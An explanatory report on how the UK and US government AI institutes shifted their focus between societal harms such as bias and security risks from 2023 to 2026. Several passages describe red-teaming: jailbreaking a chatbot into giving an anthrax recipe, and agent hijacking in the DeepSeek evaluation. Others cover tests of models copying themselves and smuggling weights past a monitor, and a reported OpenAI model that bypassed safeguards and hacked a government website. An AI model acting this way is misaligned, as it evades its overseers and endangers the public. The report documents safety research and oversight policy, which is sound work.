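# How Government AI Institutes Shift Between Societal Harms and Security Risks

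## What are government AI institutes, and which risks can they work on?

A government AI institute is a small public body that tests advanced AI systems and tells the government what they can do and how they might cause harm. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced an institute the same month. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British and American bodies have both changed their names, so this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US centre".

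Government AI institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build these models, and in 2023 those companies also did most of the testing. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued for a public body on the grounds that developers' safety research followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. Some national security tests also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

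### What an institute does

Most of the institutes' work starts from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. To measure what a model can do, evaluators give it a task and see how far it gets. One of the UK institute's tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

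The institute tests safeguards with a red team, staff who play the attacker. The same newspaper watched four of them try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused their direct requests. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it returned a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest ChatGPT. The red team passes such findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the weakness and report back.

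A test that finds a danger is much stronger evidence than a test that finds nothing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded at the outset that evaluations might not reveal everything a system can do or confirm that safeguards work. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, which the UK institute now studies as a separate subject.

The institutes also do research. The UK's AI Security Institute works on better safeguards, alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how people can oversee a system that does not). According to its *About* page, it also offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers and gives away its testing software, Inspect.

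Guidance is a larger part of the American centre's work. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's recent publications include a set of key practices from the centre on preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate models. Such guidance is voluntary for companies.

Government AI institutes can also advise ministers. On 30 November 2026 the UK institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks. The Straits Times, in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quoted their view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for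 substantially more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. In the accompanying statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement through the G20 group of large economies. The directors' role was to assess the technology, while the prime minister decided how to respond.

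### Testing by permission

Before release, a frontier model normally runs only on computers that its developer controls. Anyone else who wants to test it then needs pre-deployment access, which is the developer's permission to examine a model before the public can use it. Developers usually grant this access voluntarily. In 2023, the British government made information-sharing voluntary. The New York Times found that in 2026 the UK institute still had no regulatory power and its researchers received no information about how companies train their top models.

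The American arrangement is similar. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. NIST calls such agreements voluntary on the centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name.

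Developers can therefore choose which institutes get access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. An institute that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. This need not stop it from reporting problems, and the UK institute has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it cannot compel a company to grant access.

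Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so an institute can test the models without asking them. The US centre did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The drawback is that everyone else can already download the model by the time the institute tests it.

A regulator has stronger powers than the UK institute. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), drew a comparison with American car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The UK institute prescribes no such standards. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator", that it will not designate any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for release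 decisions. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, repeated the institute's description of its role as a "supplementary layer of oversight". When the prime minister wanted more openness from AI companies in November 2026, he asked them for it and offered the institute's evaluations as help.

Government AI institutes have influence mainly through their findings, so most of their power lies in choosing which risks to measure.

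### The kinds of risk

*Societal harms* are harms from AI already in use that fall on people or groups, such as biased decisions, misinformation, or emotional dependence on chatbots. A simple example is a chatbot encouraging a user to do something harmful, and the British government could already cite such cases in 2023. Many of these harms build up through ordinary use and are hard to see in a laboratory. The department expected to study them partly after release, using usage data and incident reports, so early access to the model matters less than it does for a weapons test.

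*Security risks* are AI-enabled threats that states treat as matters of national security or serious crime. In November 2026 a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline. While investigations were still under way, Burnham told the parliamentary committee that there was evidence of AI assistance.

*Catastrophic risks* are risks of harm on a very large scale, whether from misuse or from loss of control. The standard example is a person who uses a model's help to make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. The red team's anthrax recipe is only partial evidence about this risk, because somebody with a recipe still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work without failing or getting caught.

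*Loss of control* means AI systems acting in ways their operators don't intend and can't reliably stop. In a small real case that came to light in September 2026, an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website to get health statistics, AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Security risks and catastrophic risks only partly overlap. The attack on the pensions ministry was a security matter but far from catastrophic. A catastrophic loss of control might involve neither hostile states nor criminals, the adversaries that security agencies exist to deal with. Whether a body with a security remit covers such an accident depends on how its ministers and managers interpret the remit.

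### Cases that fit more than one category

Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk that is hard to assign to one category. In its 2023 list of evaluation priorities, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put human persuasion under "dual-use capabilities", alongside disinformation campaigns and weapons, but also listed manipulation and persuasion under "societal impacts". It put the ability to deceive human operators under loss of control. The UK institute's later list of research areas has a similar overlap, with a separate entry for "human influence" and the manipulation of humans also listed under "autonomy".

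The risk categories overlap because the same AI capability can fall into several of them. A 2025 study by the institute found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. If a foreign government uses that ability to interfere in an election, it is a security risk. If a popular chatbot nudges millions of users towards one view without anyone planning it, the result is a societal harm. If a model persuades its supervisor not to switch it off, the result is a loss of control. The category depends on who is doing the persuading and why, but researchers could study all three cases with much the same experiment, by measuring what people think before and after a conversation.

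AI-generated child sexual abuse material is hard to classify for another reason. It counts as a societal harm because it hurts particular children, especially when an offender has altered photographs of real ones, and because it comes from tools already in circulation. It also counts as a security risk under the definition above because producing it is a serious crime, although few people would call it a threat to the state. An institute could therefore drop societal harms as a category and still work on this material without contradicting itself.

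Cybercrime is hard to classify as a societal harm or a security risk because its scale and targets vary. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists it alongside impersonation scams and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money, passwords or access). A criminal can imitate a relative's voice to steal a pensioner's savings, or use the same technique on an official to get the password to a government network. *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists "cyber misuse" and "criminal misuse" as separate research areas, but a fraud that begins with a hacked email account belongs in both.

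The labels partly describe a harm and partly reflect a view about who should respond to it. A minister can move a subject to a different heading while the researchers continue the same experiments. A heading can also remain after the staff who worked under it have left.

### Stated and working mandates

It therefore helps to distinguish an institute's *stated mandate*, the purpose stated in its founding documents and by ministers, from its *working mandate*, what its staff, money and output actually go to.

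The US centre shows how far an institute's mandate and its actual work can differ, and how hard the difference is to measure. NIST gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also meant to assess foreign systems, draw up guidelines and represent American interests abroad. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. It may therefore not be doing everything in its mandate. But it may still be testing models and keeping the results within government, and it has issued its guidance on incidents under its newest name.

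Although its name mentions only security, Britain's AI Security Institute has a Societal Resilience Team. The institute gave the team the job of monitoring how organisations use frontier AI in different settings and providing risk assessments to the government.

Budgets, job advertisements, team lists and publications are the usual evidence for a working mandate, and each has gaps. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and objectives. A count of its papers will therefore probably understate its work on weapons and cyberattacks, where secrecy matters most, and overstate the share of its research that is on society. Even an institute with over 100 technical staff has to leave a good deal undone, whether or not work on one kind of risk takes resources from another.

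### Names since 2023

Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported the British change of name, and ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* covers the launch of the US centre under its second name. The US centre's third name, which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The UK institute kept its name when the government moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, a move the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* in July 2026.

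| Date | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By October 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

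## What did the UK institute drop in 2025, and what did it keep?

In February 2025, British ministers removed bias from the UK institute's remit and gave it more work on crime. The institute kept its research on loss of control. It also kept most of its research on how chatbots affect their users, although much of that work concerns societal harms rather than security.

### The remit in 2023

In November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The mission doesn't single out any kind of risk, and the department added that both safety and security were in scope. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply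 concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The department grouped its evaluation priorities under four headings: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects on users and damage to trust in institutions. The department also suggested research on ways to find bias in companies' training data. In evaluating societal impacts, it planned to build on earlier work by outside bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London that later became a prominent critic of the 2025 change. The priorities did not include freedom of speech, and the closest entries were about disinformation and democracy.

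The plan became narrower within three months. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, with four areas for testing before release: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Misuse now meant only cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Societal impacts stayed on the list, and the institute hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as a research director to lead that work (Hogarth, 2024, *Third progress report*).

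### The bias experiments

The institute's 2024 account describes two experiments on bias. One looked at how AI systems depict different groups of people, and the other at whether they give different groups different advice.

The experiment on depiction repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which showed that image generators produce stereotypes when a prompt describes a person's character or circumstances. The institute's researchers gave the same prompts to a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures looked better than before, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

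The institute designed the experiment on advice itself. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, and asked a language model to recommend a career. The model played the part of a friend who had got to know the user over time, as some existing apps do. The researchers chose careers because different careers pay differently, so biased advice could have a measurable cost for the person who takes it.

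The published example is a teenager who likes French and history. When told that the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When told that the parents were less affluent, with nothing else about the teenager changed, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

The 80-point gap is unlikely to be noise, but it comes from one profile and one model, and the institute gave no average across the profiles. The institute prepared the work as a demonstration for the Bletchley Park summit and said the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluations. The experiment also had no human participants, so it didn't test whether real teenagers would follow the advice.

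The institute already planned for its next studies to use more realistic conversations and concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on how people feel and what they believe. So the societal impacts team was turning towards persuasion and emotional attachment a year before ministers excluded bias. Bias was still in the institute's plans, however. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, an article for Fortune, noted that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce social biases.

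### The announcement and the letter

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would focus on serious AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

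The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its tasks included finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* later described an early project on criminal misuse. Researchers wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from an employer without getting caught. They sent many reworded versions to different models, and another model graded each answer as a refusal, insubstantial help or substantial help. The tests covered only text and single questions. They measured whether a model would help, but not whether its help would make a criminal more successful.

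Kyle explained the exclusion of bias in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination. He also said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

The career-advice experiment is a good test of the argument about scientists and politicians. Counting how often a model recommends diplomacy to richer and poorer teenagers is ordinary measurement, but choosing which groups to compare and deciding which differences are unfair involve political judgement. Research on political persuasion requires similar judgements, because somebody has to choose the issues and decide when influence becomes manipulation. The institute kept that research, so the need for political judgement can't be the whole reason it dropped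 bias.

The institute was still concerned about loss of control. In the speech, Kyle said that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. The press release didn't mention this, and Meyer wrongly concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok".

Kyle (2025) put the point in writing ten days later, in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this. The letter gave the institute ministerial backing to keep studying accidents that involve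 no criminal or hostile state, even though its new name suggested a focus on adversaries.

### Where bias was supposed to go

Kyle also wrote in his letter to Onwurah that his department, rather than the institute, was addressing bias and freedom of speech. It was doing so, he wrote, through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Assurance means checking AI systems so that the organisations that buy and use them have grounds to trust them.

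The government continued its assurance work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a 2025 government roadmap that aims to make the assurance industry more professional, and an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. In the roadmap, the government estimated that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The policy is partly economic, and growth in the industry would not show how much of its work concerns bias.

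As Kyle described them, neither programme directly replaced what the institute could have done. One supports people developing remedies, and the other promotes responsible adoption of AI across the economy. Under the 2023 plan, a public body would have tested the most advanced models for bias before and after release, and compared successive models. Kyle also didn't mention freedom of speech when describing the two programmes, although he named it alongside bias as a subject his department was handling.

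### Had the focus always been on security?

The government presented the change as both a new focus and continuity. In the press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said: "The Institute’s focus from the start has been on security". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

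If Hogarth meant that security was the institute's only focus, his claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier documents. Societal impacts was one of the four areas for testing, and he had announced Summerfield's appointment himself. He may have meant that most of the effort went into security. That is plausible, but checking it would require knowing how the institute spent its money and staff time, not just its stated mandate.

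Kyle's claim has more support. The institute had published little on bias, and its plans for 2024 focused on other topics, so the exclusion may have stopped few projects or none. But excluding future work still matters when there is little current work. The career-advice experiment would be easy to repeat on each new generation of models, and the results would show whether the problem was getting better or worse. After February 2025, the institute was under a clear instruction from its minister not to focus on bias.

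Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit exclusion, and that the government risked neglecting harms it had promised to tackle through its AI institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and argued that inaction could turn the public against the technology. He also said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to deal with these harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

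Kyle answered Birtwistle's question about other plans in his letter, at least in outline. The government could also have defended the exclusion with the institute's own founding principles, by arguing that a small public body should leave work on bias to others. The 2023 paper said the institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run a career-advice test, whereas some weapons tests require secret knowledge.

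This defence is weakest on access, because outside researchers can usually test a model only after its release and rarely see how people use it. The 2023 plan would have let the institute test models before release and see how people used them. Whether Birtwistle's concern is justified therefore depends largely on whether bias is worth catching before release. There is a reasonable case that it is for a chatbot that millions of people consult about jobs.

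### What stayed

The research agenda that the institute published after its renaming has six areas of risk. The table compares them with the earlier plans.

| Subject | Plans in 2023 and 2024 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Evaluation priority, with two experiments | Excluded as a focus |
| Privacy harms | Evaluation priority | Not named in any of the six areas |
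| Persuasion and manipulation | Evaluation priority | Human Influence |
| Emotional attachment to AI | Part of "psychological impacts" | Human Influence |
| Effects of widespread use | Studies of how people use AI | Societal Resilience |
| Crime other than hacking | No separate area | Criminal Misuse |
| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Testing area | Cyber Misuse and Dual-use Science |
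| Loss of control | Testing area | Autonomous Systems |

In 2025 the AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias but started Societal Resilience, an activity that covers a large societal subject. The institute planned to add interviews and case studies to its data on how people use AI. The possible risks it lists include overreliance on AI, job losses that threaten economic stability, and AI agents that destabilise markets when they interact, few of which are security risks in the ordinary sense.

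The institute probably kept these subjects partly because it could connect them to severe harm or national security, its main criteria for choosing what to study. It said its research on human influence would help it assess tricks used in cyber-attacks. It also described the ability to deceive people as a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control. Unequal career advice has no such obvious connection to security.

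The line between what the institute dropped and what it kept is not very clear. One planned Human Influence project would examine whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms people's wellbeing. The earlier bias experiment was also about career advice. The new project was about effects on users in general, but researchers could still use its data to compare richer and poorer participants.

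#### Persuasion

The largest societal study from this period is about political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants in total, that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Five of the ten authors were affiliated with the institute, including Summerfield, who had led its societal impacts work since 2024. The preprint came out in July 2025, five months after the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, which later announced the paper's publication in *Science*.

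Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They found that post-training, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, and the instructions given to the model mattered more than the model's size or its ability to tailor arguments to each person, which many people had feared would bring unprecedented influence. Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions increased it by as much as 27%. These percentages are differences in effect between chatbots, not shares of participants who changed their minds.

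The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. The successful methods worked by getting models to present a lot of information quickly, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. Ministers had told the institute to leave freedom of speech alone, but its researchers were still producing some of the most detailed evidence on political misinformation from chatbots.

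The post-training result matters for policy because it suggests that companies with the largest models aren't the only ones that can build persuasive AI. A political campaign or a foreign government might get much of the effect by adapting a smaller model. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Outside a study, many people would ignore the chatbot or hear the other side soon afterwards.

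*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a follow-up preprint released in June, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Earlier research had mostly compared it with ordinary people recruited online. In the first study, AI competed on social and political issues with three groups: randomly chosen online workers, the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The preprint found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. The text format probably helped AI, because a model can write detailed replies almost instantly, while debaters can't use their voice and presence. But people also normally use chatbots through text, and campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters.

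#### Emotional attachment

The Human Influence team also studies parasocial relationships with AI, in which a person forms a one-sided emotional bond with the system. The institute is concerned that such a bond makes people easier to manipulate. It planned experiments to test whether long conversations with models that actively seek a relationship change users' preferences or behaviour.

The team had already surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans. Most of the British respondents thought that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. These answers reflect public attitudes but are little evidence of how many people depend on chatbots emotionally, because people who disapprove of emotional chatbots may still become attached to one. The institute's planned experiments would be more informative about emotional dependence.

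#### Loss of control

The institute also continued its research on loss of control, in line with Kyle's letter. It built a set of 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while it does a legitimate job and another AI system monitors it.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarised the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, which covered political persuasion as well as cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry and autonomy. Success rates in the self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute said models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain new computers and keep access to them. It also said it had no evidence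 of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

### The dispute over access in 2026

By 2026 the greatest threat to the institute's security work came from the United States. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* noted a September report in the Financial Times that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have access. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States could use the model.

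On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies reviewed them. The story reached other outlets through CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

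It is unclear how much access the institute lost. De Zoete told the committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which implies a general interruption. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

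An American review need not prevent British testing if it finishes well before a model's release. But the episode showed that ministers, by focusing the institute on security, had made it more dependent on work that another government could interrupt. Early access matters most for tests of hacking and weapons capabilities, and those same capabilities give the US government a reason to control who sees a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the institute a right to see the models.

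### The letter to the prime minister

After its access was restored, the institute put loss of control at the centre of its advice to government. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded in their letter to Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they "remain highly uncertain" about this, The Straits Times reported.

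The directors' reasoning starts from the use of AI to build AI. According to the business publication Inc. Russia's account of the letter, they cited figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was overseeing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure is for a fully automated process, and Anthropic had not yet recorded one.

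If this continues, AI systems might eventually design better and better successors with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. But the directors also saw a danger in partial automation. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

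The letter also noted that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Even with better pre-deployment access, an institute that first sees a model shortly before its launch could therefore learn about important capabilities very late.

The directors said progress might slow because computing power and new training data are in short supply and because AI systems struggle to interpret ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own internal assessments, which is a serious limitation for an institute founded partly to check developers' claims.

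The institute said that within weeks it would publish draft industry standards for monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. The standards would be voluntary, as is the institute's access to the models.

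## How did the US institute's mission change across three names?

The US centre has mainly tested AI models for national security risks under all three of its names. It never planned much work on societal harms, and most of the work it planned concerned fake images, video and audio. In 2025 the Trump administration left this work out of the centre's duties and added new duties about China and foreign regulation. The centre's duties stayed the same when it took its third name, but during 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments and began to supervise its senior staff.

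### The first institute and the rest of NIST

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In a speech in London two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. She argued that everyday harms from AI can feel existential to the people they affect, and gave the example of an older man who loses his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm.

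Biden's order gave NIST narrower work than that. NIST consulted outsiders on its tasks under three sections of the order, according to the think tank IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024). Section 4.1 covered guidelines and tests for safe and secure AI, section 4.5 the labelling and detection of AI-generated content, and section 11 international standards. Biden put civil rights in a different section and gave most of the tasks in it to other departments, such as Justice and Health and Human Services.

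In May 2024 the institute published its vision, which covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Research on discrimination could have fallen under individual rights, but the institute's projects covered other subjects. Its main draft guidance, from July 2024, advised developers on how to prevent deliberate misuse of powerful models, with examples such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. A second draft followed in January 2025. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on biology, hacking and software development, but not on bias.

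The institute's clearest societal project was on synthetic content, though it was also partly about crime. In November 2024 the institute finished a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated material and to stop models from producing sexual images of children or of real adults.

Other parts of NIST did the agency's work on bias, which began before the institute existed. NIST tested face recognition software for differences between demographic groups in 2019 and published a report on managing bias in AI in 2022. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, followed in 2023 and lists managing harmful bias as one feature of trustworthy AI.

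The US institute therefore had less work on societal harms to drop than the British one did. Most federal work on AI bias took place outside the institute.

### New instructions for research partners

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it, but it lost the presidential instructions behind most of its tasks. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

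In March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that help with measurement and standards. The magazine Wired compared it with the old agreement and found that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute. NIST had also encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth in the old version, but now asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed work on tools to label synthetic content and trace where content comes from, which had been the institute's main societal subject.

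NIST had thus changed the kind of bias it wanted people to study. A researcher who measures ideological bias still has to decide which opinions count as neutral, so the new agreement did not make the work apolitical. The British government, by contrast, told its institute not to focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The words NIST deleted from the agreement are weaker evidence about the institute's own research. NIST removed "AI safety", yet the institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities. The agreement also applied to partners, who could keep studying discrimination with their own money.

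### Lutnick's six duties

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the second name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint was strange because the institute could not regulate anyone and tested models only with their developers' consent.

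Lutnick gave the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation six duties. The table compares them with what the first institute had done.

| Duty from June 2025 | Earlier work by the institute |
|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Draft guidance on misuse |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 |
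| Compare American and adversary AI, and assess foreign AI adoption and international competition | No comparable programme |
| Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No comparable programme |
| Coordinate tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | A joint taskforce from November 2024 |
| Represent American interests abroad and resist foreign regulation | International cooperation, but not against regulation |

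For the national security tests, Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", which suggests a preference for dangers that a test can show over ones that people only predict. That preference might count against some work on loss of control. Bias is missing because the duty concerns national security, not because bias can't be demonstrated, since the British career-advice experiment showed it in a test.

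The largest addition was a pair of duties concerning adversaries' AI systems. The first is to find harmful features in foreign AI, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to take control of a system. The second is to assess who is ahead in AI. A finding that Chinese models trail American ones by several months is useful to ministers and investors, but it measures competitive position rather than harm.

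The centre's standards work changed mostly in purpose. It still writes voluntary guidelines, but Lutnick also wanted it to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

The centre is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, which is a trade policy role. Other countries' institutes are also its research partners, and they may trust its technical advice less if it has an interest in the result. Cooperation has nevertheless continued. NIST lists key practices on evaluation from the international network whose first meeting the United States hosted in 2024. The network has since dropped "AI safety institutes" from its name.

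In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump added to these duties by asking the centre to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, to evaluate Chinese systems, and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, quotes another task from the plan, which is for NIST and the centre to work with industry so that standards and response plans account for AI failures.

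### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on 30 September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four reference models. The reference models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of the evaluation was conventional security testing. One part measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent comes across an attacker's instructions, for example in an email, and follows them instead of its user's. The centre plants these attacks in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions. When researchers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards,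 the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Another part measured political content. The centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Such answers may still have been rare, since the ratio alone does not show how often the models gave them.

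This measure requires somebody to assess content by choosing the topics, deciding which claims count as party narratives and judging whether an answer is misleading. Peter Kyle had said that the UK institute's scientists should not make this kind of judgement about bias. Lutnick listed the task as a security duty, under "malign foreign influence". The Action Plan, however, puts it in a section on free speech and American values, beside an instruction to remove references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's risk framework.

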